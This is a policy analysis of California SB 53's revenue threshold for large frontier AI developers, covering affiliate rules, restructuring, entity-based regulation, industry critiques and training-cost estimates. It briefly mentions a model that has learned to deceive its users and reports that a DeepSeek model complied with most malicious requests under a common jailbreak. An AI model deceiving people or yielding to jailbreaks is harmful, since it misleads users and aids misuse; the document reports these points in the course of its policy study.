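Silicon UK, citing Reuters, put OpenAI's revenue at $3.7 billion for 2024 and reported that the company expected more than $12 billion for 2025. OpenAI has postponed its share listing to 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so these figures come from press reports rather than published accounts. But the 2024 figure is more than seven times the threshold, and neither gross nor net booking would bring it below $500 million.

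### Why an investor need not be an affiliate

Anthropic was below the $500 million threshold in 2025 only if neither Amazon nor Google, which have each invested billions of dollars in it, counts as an affiliate. If either did, that company's entire revenue would count, and Anthropic would have been above the threshold in every year of its existence.

Affiliation under SB 53 depends on control, whether direct or through intermediaries. Other statutes define an affiliate in nearly the same words and then explain what control means. In California's banking law, *Financial Code section 1470* (Public.Law) has the same definition of an affiliate and leaves the meaning of "control" to another section. *South Dakota § 58-17E-1* (Counsel Stack, 2026) defines control as the power to direct, held directly or indirectly. *Tex. Ins. Code Section 228.002* (Public.Law), which covers part of the Texas insurance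 code, is much stricter and makes two companies affiliates at 10 percent of the voting interests. SB 53 sets no percentage, so a court would probably ask who has the power to run the developer.

On that reading, Amazon does not control Anthropic. Amazon's economic stake is roughly 9 percent, according to a Bloomberg calculation reported by Hindustan Times. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure that limits such investors' power. Strategic business partners mainly hold stock with no vote except where the law requires one. A trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board, and a company owned by the seven founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most other stockholder matters. That majority comes from a special share the founders receive only when Anthropic goes public, but a 9 percent stake would be well short of control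 even before then.

One argument that cloud companies control Anthropic is that it depends on them heavily. It buys much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, sells nearly half its output through cloud companies, and has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036. A supplier on that scale has a great deal of leverage, but leverage over a company's costs is different from the right to choose its directors or approve its plans. Anthropic can also make its suppliers compete with one another. A laboratory that depended on a single cloud company, and whose contract let that company veto its budget or releases, would be a closer case.

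A larger minority stake is harder to classify. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data. If Scale trained a frontier model, Meta's revenue would count toward the $500 million only if Meta controlled Scale. In a company with many small shareholders, 49 percent of the votes usually gives control. A 49 percent stake may not give control if one other person holds the remaining 51 percent or if the shares have no votes.

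Common control matters most for xAI, which makes the Grok models. Supporters of the July 2025 text believed xAI had more than $100 million in revenue, but that does not show whether it would have exceeded $500 million alone. The question hardly matters, because Elon Musk merged xAI with his social network X in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX took over the combined business in February 2026. X, then called Twitter, reported about $5.1 billion in revenue for 2021, its last full year before Musk bought it. Its sales would have had to fall by at least 90 percent from that level for X and xAI together to be below $500 million.

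Adding SpaceX's revenue makes the result more secure. Its income from rocket launches and satellite internet counts, and so does the rent Anthropic pays it for computing power under a lease through 2029. The merger dates probably don't matter, because Musk controlled the businesses before he combined them. The Act uses "natural person" in one place where it means only a human being, which suggests that "person" elsewhere includes people and companies. Two companies controlled by the same individual would therefore be affiliates even if neither owned shares in the other.

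### How a restructuring could change the result

Moving an AI laboratory into a subsidiary does not reduce the revenue counted for it, because the parent still controls it. The group would have to give up control. Suppose a company with $3 billion in revenue spins off a laboratory that earns $100 million, keeps 30 percent of the shares and leaves the founders with a majority of the votes. The laboratory's count falls to $100 million. But if the same person controls both companies after the spin-off, they remain affiliates and their revenues are still counted together.

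Suppose a laboratory is a joint venture between two giant companies that each own half and must agree on every important decision. A court might find that neither company controls the laboratory, because neither can direct it alone, and then the laboratory would count only its own revenue. The court might instead find that the companies control it jointly, and then the laboratory would also count all of both companies' revenue. If one partner had 51 percent and the usual rights of a majority owner, all of that partner's revenue would count, not just 51 percent of it.

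The date of a sale or spin-off may also matter. Suppose a group with $2 billion in 2026 revenue buys a small laboratory in March 2027. If the test counts the 2026 revenue of the laboratory's current affiliates, the laboratory becomes a large frontier developer immediately. If it counts only the revenue of companies that were affiliates during 2026, the laboratory keeps its lighter duties until January 2028. The words "together with its affiliates collectively had" allow both readings. The first fits the purpose of the test better, because the laboratory can draw on its new owner's money from the day of the purchase.

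A laboratory could also keep its revenue down without changing its owners by selling through an independent distributor. If customers pay the distributor $700 million and the distributor pays the laboratory a $450 million license fee, the laboratory records $450 million in revenue.

Companies probably wouldn't do these things just to escape SB 53. Giving up control of a valuable laboratory, or a third of its sales, costs far more than writing a framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. But companies do restructure for tax, antitrust and fundraising reasons, and such a deal could move a laboratory from one tier to the other.

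### Which developers are above the line

OpenAI, Anthropic and the SpaceX group that includes xAI all have well over $500 million in revenue. So do Google and Meta, two of the companies Wiener named when he explained the threshold. Amazon, Microsoft and large Chinese groups such as Alibaba also pass the revenue test easily. For companies of this size, the only open question is whether they have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

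Each company judges for itself whether it is a large frontier developer, and the Act does not create a public register of those that qualify. The clearest public sign that a company considers itself large is that it has published a framework to comply with the law. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the Act took effect.

Other safety frameworks are weaker evidence, because the biggest developers were publishing them before California required it. OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework and Meta its Frontier AI Framework. The Legislature found that publishing such documents was already an industry practice among the major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A company below the line may also publish a framework, though SB 53 does not require it to follow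 one.

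## What is the case for regulating by the size of the developer?

SB 53 places its heavier duties on companies and uses revenue to decide which companies are large enough to bear them. These choices are separate, since a legislature could regulate whole companies but select them by research budget, or use revenue to exempt small firms from a law about individual models.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in detail for entity-based regulation, in which a law applies because of what a company is or does, not because of the properties of one model or the way someone uses it. Ball was a policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. The Carnegie Endowment published their paper in July 2025, two months before SB 53 gained its $500 million threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan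 do not propose revenue as the measure, so the case for revenue needs other arguments.

### The company, the model or the use

Legislators could regulate the uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, instead of the companies that develop it. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that some of the most serious risks arise in training. If a model has learned to deceive people, its users will rarely be able to tell. Legislators would also have to foresee how people will use a general-purpose system, and the rules would burden far more businesses. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025 that would have required impact assessments for AI involved in decisions about jobs, credit and other services. It defined a decision so broadly, they argue, that a company advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm.

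Their objections to regulating by model matter more here, because SB 53 still relies on a compute trigger. They argue that training compute no longer predicts a model's abilities as well as it did. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to reason before it answered. Such a model does better on many tasks when it has more computing time to answer, and a count of training operations doesn't include that computing time. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it.

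Training compute is also hard to define. Developers use existing models to generate training data, and lawmakers must decide whether that computing counts. They must also decide how to count failed runs that restart from a saved copy. A harder case is a developer that uses a covered model to find a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Two states could adopt the same threshold but answer these questions differently, so one could cover a model that the other doesn't.

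A threshold for models would give companies a reason to favor interpretations of the rule, and model designs, that keep them below it. Toner and Fist, who summarized a series of workshops on defining frontier AI, compared this to bank customers splitting large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could similarly use dozens of small models working together instead of one large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that the group would be less dangerous than the single model.

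A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date as models grow. The training compute of leading systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which amounts to a sixteenfold increase in two years. At that pace, a threshold that once covered only the most advanced models would come to cover many ordinary ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe SB 1047's $100 million cost condition as an attempt to prevent this, but as computing gets cheaper, a fixed sum exempts larger and larger models. Regulators could instead keep raising the compute threshold, but they would have to revisit the rules for counting operations as training methods changed.

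A law could instead use a model's dangerous abilities as the trigger, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider such a trigger for a model that clearly showed highly dangerous abilities, but only with caution, because experts still disagree about what would count as evidence of those abilities.

SB 53 partly addresses the objection about compute. In their notes, Ball and Ramakrishnan define training compute as the computing used before reinforcement learning and other later stages. SB 53 includes those stages in its total, so it counts the training that gave o1 its reasoning ability. The total excludes the computing a model uses to answer questions, and the law has no specific rule for generated data or failed runs.

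### Risks from a developer's conduct as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan's second argument concerns dangers that no rule about a model's properties would address. A developer might guard a powerful training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such failures.

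Other risks come from combining models with each other or with a developer's other resources. A developer might have one model that can carry out long tasks on its own but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model that has some of that knowledge. Each may be fairly safe by itself, but the two together could be dangerous. Similarly, a developer that uses its own model to trade on financial markets creates risks that depend partly on its staff, strategies and other software.

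Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates banks largely as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug law starts with the individual drug, which changes little after it ships. They think AI is closer to banking because developers keep modifying their systems and attackers keep finding new ways to exploit them.

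The comparison with banks supports continuous oversight of a company, but it has little bearing on whether revenue is the right test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that American law uses a threshold of $250 billion in assets to select banks for extra scrutiny. A bank's assets are the loans and investments that could go bad, so they are closer to the source of the risk than its revenue is.

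Company-level duties also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so a rule that requires a report for each new model must say how much change makes a model new. A company can instead report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or deploying. SB 53 uses both methods, requiring regular summaries about models in internal use and transparency reports when a model is new or "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide that.

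The framework is the part of SB 53 closest to Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, since it covers internal governance, security and in-house use. But it applies only to frontier models, so a large developer need not include a group of cooperating models each trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even if the group is as capable as a frontier model. The required security section covers unreleased weights but does not mention secret training methods, so it may not cover the theft in Ball and Ramakrishnan's first example.

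They consider two objections to their proposal. One is that companies could divide their spending among several legal entities to stay below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. SB 53's rule on affiliates is also a common-control test.

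The other objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to many firms behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they do not have a very good answer for how the law should deal with those firms. They maintain only that the leading companies would still need their own rules.

### The trigger they propose

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would cover any person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must be aimed, expressly or foreseeably, at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks with adaptability or reasoning comparable to a typical human's. They offer this wording only as an illustration. They suggest that legislators could change the sum, count only spending on computing, or combine a spending test with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but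 none of their examples uses revenue.

The difference matters because their arguments about risk do not depend on sales. A laboratory with no customers can still lose its secrets, employ a saboteur or misuse a model internally. If such a laboratory spends $3 billion a year on research, their test covers it, but SB 53 treats it as a smaller frontier developer. Their test also counts planned spending, while SB 53 uses only the previous year's revenue.

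Some of the practical arguments for a company threshold also apply to one based on revenue. If it is high enough, it exempts startups and lets a government with few AI experts concentrate on a handful of companies. Another argument is that the group of leading companies will probably change more slowly than the models do, which would make a company threshold easier to maintain. This argument is weaker for revenue, because an AI company's sales can grow tenfold in a year.

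### Who can afford to comply

The simplest argument for a revenue test is that large companies can more easily afford to comply. Much of the cost is fixed, because a developer needs people to write a framework, assess its models and run a reporting channel whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If this cost every developer $2 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would take 0.4% of revenue at the $500 million threshold and a larger share from any smaller developer.

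| Annual revenue | $2 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 40% |
| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% |

The same duty costs the smallest company two-fifths of its revenue and the largest a negligible share. If compliance costs C and should take no more than a share s of revenue, the revenue threshold should be C/s. With a cost of $2 million and a limit of 1 percent, the threshold is $200 million. At the same limit, a $500 million threshold would fit a cost of $5 million.

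American law often exempts small businesses for this reason. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of federal wage law, which exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from its recordkeeping duties. It recommends that a threshold match the purpose of the law, and names revenue and number of employees as suitable measures for protecting startups. Revenue works better than headcount for AI because leading developers can have few employees relative to their importance.

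The argument is weaker for companies that train frontier models, because their revenue does not show how much money they have. The computing for a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in mid-2024, by the estimate given earlier. The assumed $2 million is less than 3 percent of that. A laboratory with $5 million in revenue that can pay for such a run has other money, probably from investors, and can almost certainly afford to write a framework.

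Small developers may find it harder to spare skilled staff than money. A laboratory with 30 employees might have to take several researchers off other work to assess catastrophic risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises a similar concern that startups unable to manage even a basic outside audit might decide not to launch a product. SB 53 no longer requires audits, so it would demand less of a small team.

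Established companies can also benefit from costly rules that keep out new rivals, and exempting smaller developers reduces that danger. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, approved of the distinction between large and small companies. He said Anthropic wanted to avoid holding back its rivals, or even being accused of it.

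But one of Anthropic's arguments for SB 53 also counts against the revenue test. In a letter of support printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company warned that without the bill, laboratories might cut back their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete, and it praised the bill for creating "a level playing field". Smaller frontier developers can still cut back these programs to save money, which matters more if they compete closely with the large ones.

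### Accounts and calendars

The Working Group set out three practical tests for a threshold: how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how easily it can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can check the result. It warned that when companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may do nothing, and cited earlier AI policy in New York as an example.

Revenue is easy to measure because companies already calculate it, often with an audit. A company raising money also usually wants to show investors high sales, which would conflict with a much lower figure given to the state. Developers have no similar reason to avoid understating training compute, which they can keep secret from both investors and the state.

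An audit would not settle every case, however. Auditors check revenue against accounting standards, not against SB 53's undefined phrase "annual gross revenues". They also normally audit one company together with its subsidiaries. If one person controls two separate companies, SB 53 adds their revenues together, but there may be no audited figure for the combined total.

A revenue test also sets a company's status on January 1 for the whole year. Under a test based only on the model, a company might have duties for one model and none for the next. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer keeps its company-wide duties however many more frontier models it trains that year, so it can hire permanent safety staff and plan its reports.

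This certainty covers only the revenue half of the test. A company with $10 billion in revenue that has never trained a frontier model has no duties on January 1. If it begins a training run on May 3 that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, it becomes a large frontier developer that day. The National Law Review therefore advises companies to keep checking their position. The yearly status also brings the time lag described above.

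### Use and power

Revenue may also indicate how many people rely on a developer's models, since more users generally mean more revenue. A developer that charges $20 a month needs about 2.1 million subscribers to earn $500 million a year. Widespread use can be dangerous even when a model has no catastrophic abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system used by hundreds of millions of people, businesses and agencies, where one successful attack could make countless other systems fail at once.

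Revenue can be a poor measure of how many people use a developer's AI, because prices vary. A developer that gives its model away as a free download might have 100 million users and no sales, while a company that sells expensive software to a few hundred banks might pass $500 million with few users. Because SB 53 counts the whole corporate group's revenue, a developer can also exceed the threshold through sales of other products, such as groceries or rockets, when hardly anyone uses its AI. Legislators who care mainly about reach could count users directly, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Counting users is harder for downloadable models because their developers often do not know who runs them.

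How widely a model is used is also only loosely related to the harms that SB 53 defines as catastrophic, since a single user could be enough to make a weapon.

In its letter, Anthropic argued instead that SB 53 rightly exempts smaller companies because they are "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not bear unnecessary burdens. In its public endorsement, Anthropic (2025) said the same of startups. An analysis in Lawfare goes further, claiming that the $500 million threshold ensures that responsibility falls on the companies with the most powerful systems.

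Anthropic's claim that small companies are unlikely to train frontier models is reasonable as a general prediction, because training a leading model is expensive. But the revenue test affects only developers that have trained a frontier model or begun to train one, since the compute trigger already leaves all others outside the Act. The claim therefore does not justify exempting a small company that has trained a frontier model.

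The argument is stronger as a claim about degrees of power. As training runs grow, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations will fall further behind the leaders, and the richest companies will probably train most of the largest models. A revenue test could then single out the leading developers without a change to the compute trigger. This depends on companies with more money continuing to build more powerful models. A cheaper training method would weaken the argument, as would investors willing to spend billions on a laboratory with no sales. Anthropic warned that the compute trigger might miss some powerful models but expressed no similar reservation about revenue.

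### Why SB 53 uses both tests

SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers that meet two tests, first one for the model and then one for the company's revenue. Early compute thresholds effectively tested for both, because only rich companies could afford very large training runs. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) explained that this let regulators watch a few large companies that could best bear the burden. He expected more companies to reach the frontier if reasoning methods replaced ever larger training runs. A separate revenue test would still keep the heavier duties on large companies, but smaller newcomers would have only the lighter ones.

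The hybrid avoids one of the two problems that led the Working Group to caution against general company-level thresholds. A revenue test alone would cover huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI, but SB 53 excludes them unless they train a frontier model. The Working Group's other concern was that small companies can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. SB 53 addresses this only through the lighter duties it places on lower-tier developers.

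Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipated a similar combination, with research or computing expenditure in place of revenue. They thought a law with a model trigger and company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step toward a fully entity-based one, but would keep some of the faults of a model trigger. SB 53 has those faults, since a company with $20 billion in revenue and ten capable models, each trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, has none of the Act's duties for developers. If it trains one model past 10^26, it must publish a framework, but only for that model.

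## Does a developer's revenue tell us anything about risk?

A developer's revenue affects how easily it can pay for safety work, but not what its model can do. Suppose two developers train identical models with 2 × 10^26 operations, and one had $5 billion in revenue last year while the other had $50 million. If one model can help someone make a chemical weapon, so can the other. But SB 53 requires only the developer with $5 billion in revenue to publish a framework for managing that danger.

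Revenue could still be an indirect sign of risk if companies with low sales built weaker models. The evidence that they do is mixed, and some of the best-known examples in the debate concern SB 53's compute trigger more than its revenue test.

### The trade associations' letter

In a September 2025 letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to the revenue test and asked for a focus on "model risk, not developer size". They argued that small companies can build risky models with capabilities similar to those of large developers' models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They thought the bill would impose significant costs on responsible developers without addressing those dangers.

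The September 5 text placed lighter duties on every frontier developer and heavier duties only on those with at least $500 million in revenue. The associations described it as covering models above 10^26 operations only if the developer had that much revenue, which is true only of the heavier duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the lighter duties in the same document in which it printed the associations' letter. The associations' description fits the July version better, because that version placed no duties on developers below its revenue threshold.

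The correction only partly answers their objection. A smaller frontier developer still has no duty to assess whether its model is dangerous, and the Attorney General cannot seek SB 53's civil penalty against it.

The associations wanted a "risk-based framework for all frontier models", but they also wanted lighter requirements. In the same letter, they called quarterly reporting unnecessary and the $1 million penalty excessive. They also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. A law with fewer duties for everyone might have satisfied them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's members include Google, Amazon and Meta, which would benefit if smaller rivals had to follow the same rules. These companies therefore have a commercial interest in the argument, though that does not make it wrong.

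### The Working Group's caution

To support their case, the associations quoted *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in which Newsom's Working Group called generic company-level thresholds "generally undesirable". This was awkward for the bill's supporters, because the committee had said SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also credits the Working Group with "sound principles".

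As described earlier, the Working Group was concerned that such thresholds could overlook small developers like DeepSeek and cover huge companies in other industries.

The associations left out a sentence between these two points, in which the Working Group noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be relatively small by conventional measures such as number of employees. The concern about overlooking important developers therefore applies especially to tests based on headcount. All three companies meet SB 53's revenue test, since each is in a corporate group with far more than $500 million in revenue.

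The letter also omitted the Working Group's main advice, to match the threshold to the purpose of the rule. For a rule meant to prevent the misuse of dangerous capabilities, the group suggested classifying developers by how their models perform in tests of those capabilities.

SB 53 aims to protect startups and to prevent catastrophes. Revenue is a suitable measure for the first aim, but capability tests are a closer match for the second. However, a developer cannot test a model before building it, and the Working Group acknowledged that experts had not agreed on which tests to trust. Legislators who wanted companies to know their duties before training began could not have relied on test results alone.

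### What DeepSeek shows

DeepSeek is a poor example of a company that the revenue test exempts. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek built R1 from an earlier model, V3. It had trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 37 billion of the model's parameters were active for each token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

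6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about a thirtieth of SB 53's compute threshold, and the reinforcement learning that produced R1 added comparatively little. DeepSeek would have had no duties under SB 53 for these models even with $50 billion in revenue. Legislators would have had to lower the compute threshold to cover them, since removing the revenue test alone would have made no difference.

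DeepSeek may not be small under SB 53's definition either. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed it. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so DeepSeek's total would include the fund's.

The example does show that a company with relatively little computing power can come close to the leaders. This weakens the case for using either compute or revenue as a measure of danger, and better training methods could weaken it further. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, so a fixed threshold will miss newer models that are just as powerful. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in January 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in May 2027. A developer of any size could then build such a model without meeting the compute trigger.

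The revenue test affects only developers that have passed 10^26 operations and have $500 million or less in revenue. That group may grow. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (July 2026) reported that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations, but that analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These figures count models, and one company may train several. But as computing gets cheaper, a large training run will be weaker evidence of its developer's wealth. If the price fell by 30 percent a year, a run that cost $70 million in mid-2024 would cost about $17 million in mid-2028.

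### Companies near the threshold

Shortly before the Legislature's final vote in September 2025, Neil Chilson argued in *More on SB 53*, in his newsletter *Getting Out of Control*, that exempting developers with less revenue contradicts the bill's own rationale: "A 10^26‑FLOP model doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it." Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute and was previously chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, according to Tech Policy Press' *Neil Chilson*.

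Chilson considers the risks small and thinks SB 53 costs more than it is worth for companies of any size, so he is not asking for heavier duties on startups. But he argues that legislators who do believe in the risks have no risk-based reason to exempt a company because of its revenue. He attributes the exemption to Wiener's coalition-building.

He also acknowledged the practical argument that an exemption keeps compliance costs from shutting out new competitors. The exemption could even encourage newcomers to attempt very large training runs. This would help competition, but if those runs are dangerous, more of them would take place at companies with no duty to assess the danger.

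Chilson objects on economic grounds that a threshold imposes different costs on companies doing the same thing, which can discourage a firm just below the line from growing. His example is France, where additional legal duties begin at 50 employees and economists have found that firms cluster just below that number.

For an AI laboratory, this effect is probably small at present. Suppose the heavier duties cost $2 million a year, the illustrative figure used earlier, and the laboratory makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. It would need $10 million in extra sales to cover the cost, so it would gain from holding its revenue down only if that revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $510 million. A laboratory whose annual revenue grows tenfold a year would pass through that range in about three days, while one growing by 5 percent a year would take about five months.

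The incentive would be stronger if legislators attached more expensive duties, such as independent audits, to the same threshold. If compliance cost $20 million, a laboratory would need $100 million in additional sales to break even, so the range would extend to $600 million.

Chilson also mentioned that large buyers can outsource a regulated activity to smaller, exempt companies. For example, a bank with $50 billion in revenue might pay an independent laboratory to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The computing would have cost about $140 million at mid-2024 prices. If the laboratory charged the bank $200 million and had $40 million in other revenue, its $240 million total would keep it in the lower tier. The bank might have no duties, although the Act does not specify whether a customer that commissions a model has "trained" it.

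### Large companies from other industries

Chilson also objected that the test counts company-wide revenue. He cited a NAICS Association count of about 9,100 American companies with more than $500 million in sales in 2024, including banks, hospital systems, retailers and manufacturers. He argued that the bill could discourage such companies from building their own frontier models.

The compute trigger mostly resolves this objection and the Working Group's concern about companies that are only exploring AI. Revenue alone would not make any of the 9,100 companies a large frontier developer. Chilson himself expected nearly all companies outside the AI industry to license a model whether or not SB 53 passed, because training one is expensive and difficult.

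The Chinese company Xiaomi is a useful test because it trains its own models and had about $50 billion in revenue in 2024, largely from phones and household devices. In December 2025 it released MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 15 billion active parameters and was trained on 27 trillion tokens. The same rule of thumb gives about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fortieth of the 10^26 threshold. Even a model with 45 billion active parameters would need about 370 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. There is no public evidence that any Xiaomi model has passed it, so the company's revenue alone gives it no duties under SB 53.

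If Xiaomi began a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations, its phone sales would immediately make it a large frontier developer. An independent laboratory with $100 million in revenue and an identical model would have only the lighter duties. This difference makes sense if the aim is to match duties to a company's resources, but it doesn't reflect how dangerous the models are.

Fine-tuning could bring far more companies from other industries under the Act. Chilson believed that a large company could license someone else's model and customize it without becoming a frontier developer. A reader disputed this in a comment on his article, citing the Act's rule for counting computing operations, which is unclear on this point. If the reader is right, a hospital group with $2 billion in revenue might need a full safety framework after lightly fine-tuning a downloaded model that another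 company had trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The definition of a frontier developer supports Chilson's reading, because it refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". Under the broader reading, the Working Group's concern about companies in other industries would be a serious problem for SB 53.

### How far smaller developers trail

Available comparisons suggest that companies with little revenue trail the leaders by months. The exemption would matter much less if they trailed by many years. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

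Neither estimate compares developers by revenue. Alibaba and Meta, which have both released open-weight models, have revenues far above $500 million. A company with much less money might be further behind than these averages suggest. The figures do show that developers outside the leading American laboratories can catch up with earlier frontier models fairly quickly.

A gap of several months between large and small developers has some value for safety. Suppose a large developer finds in March that its model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and a smaller developer's model reaches the same ability in August. The large developer's risk assessment could give officials and other laboratories five months to prepare. Software companies could use a similar delay to fix security weaknesses before more attackers had access to a capable model. This is a reason to put the heavier duties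 on large developers first, but the benefit depends on those developers finding the danger and disclosing enough for others to act on it.

A dangerous capability remains dangerous after the leading models surpass it. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the possible harm, not by how a model ranks against its rivals. If a large developer's model could help kill more than 50 people in March, a smaller developer's model with the same ability could do so in August. The smaller developer would have no duty under the law to assess that risk, even if the larger one had already published a warning about it.

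Capability comparisons also leave out safeguards. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, evaluated several DeepSeek models and found them behind leading American models in capability. It also found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals. The American models in the comparison complied with 8 percent. A less capable model can therefore be easier to misuse. Users can also remove the safeguards from their own copies of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

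The results show why a developer's models cannot be assumed safe just because the developer is behind the frontier. They do not establish that low revenue causes weak safeguards, since they concern only one company, and its group revenue may be substantial.

### The risk the Legislature left for later

The Legislature acknowledged this problem in its findings, which AGORA reproduces. It aimed to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." It also found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

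According to the first finding, small companies are behind the frontier, but the second leaves open the possibility that one might not be. SB 53 already covers such a company if its model passes 10^26 operations, but imposes only the lighter duties. The findings therefore justify the exemption as a judgment about present risks, and legislators remain free to change it.

Under the July 2025 version of the bill, if the Attorney General determined that developers with fewer resources, or developers behind the frontier, posed a substantial catastrophic risk, he had to report this to the Legislature and propose a way to manage the risk. According to the committee's earlier analysis, he could not add those developers to the definition himself.

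The enacted law has no equivalent duty. Instead, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, and the Act directs it to keep the definition of a large frontier developer focused on "well-resourced" companies. The department could still discuss risks from smaller developers, because it must assess recent evidence relevant to the Act's purposes. Incident reports may also reveal a problem, but three of the four reporting categories apply only after harm has occurred.

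The baseline standards that Newsom recommended in November 2026 would go further and apply to all AI companies. The summary in Random Lengths News does not mention a revenue exemption. Chilson had advised companies relying on SB 53's exemption to plan for legislators finding the political will to narrow or remove it.

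## Which well-funded laboratories avoid the heavier duties?

The revenue test lightens a company's duties only if the company trains a model with more than 10^26 operations while its corporate group has annual revenue of $500 million or less. Several laboratories have raised enough money from investors to do that, but there is no public evidence that any has done so yet. This gap in the law therefore appears to be hypothetical for now.

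### What a training run costs

Suppose the kind of chip most laboratories used in 2024 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours, which costs roughly $140 million to $210 million at a rental price of $2 to $3 per hour. The $70 million estimate for mid-2024 implies a price of about $1 per hour at the same speed, which is low for a laboratory that rents its chips.

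Laboratories now have faster chips. Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded in 2025, trained its first model entirely on Nvidia's GB300 systems, according to *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* in The Indian Express. The second row of the table assumes a newer chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second and rents for $4 to $6 an hour. These figures are illustrative, because rental prices vary with contract length and customer size.

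| Assumed chip | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Assumed hourly price | Cost of the run | Runs that $2 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second | 69 million | $2 to $3 | $140 million to $210 million | 10 to 14 |
| Newer, 10^15 useful operations per second | 28 million | $4 to $6 | $110 million to $170 million | 12 to 18 |

No laboratory would spend all its money on final training runs, because it also has to pay staff, buy data and run experiments beforehand. If those other expenses came to four times the cost of the final run, each model would cost about $560 million to $830 million with the newer chip, and $2 billion would cover two or three models. That is still enough to bring a laboratory under the Act before it has any customers.

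A chip seller may also invest in the laboratories it supplies. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a laboratory with no product, took a large investment from Nvidia in July 2026 and said the investment would let SSI increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). SSI has not published how much computing power it had before the increase. As an illustration, a laboratory with 3,000 of the newer chips would need more than a year to reach 10^26 operations, while one with 30,000 would need about 39 days.

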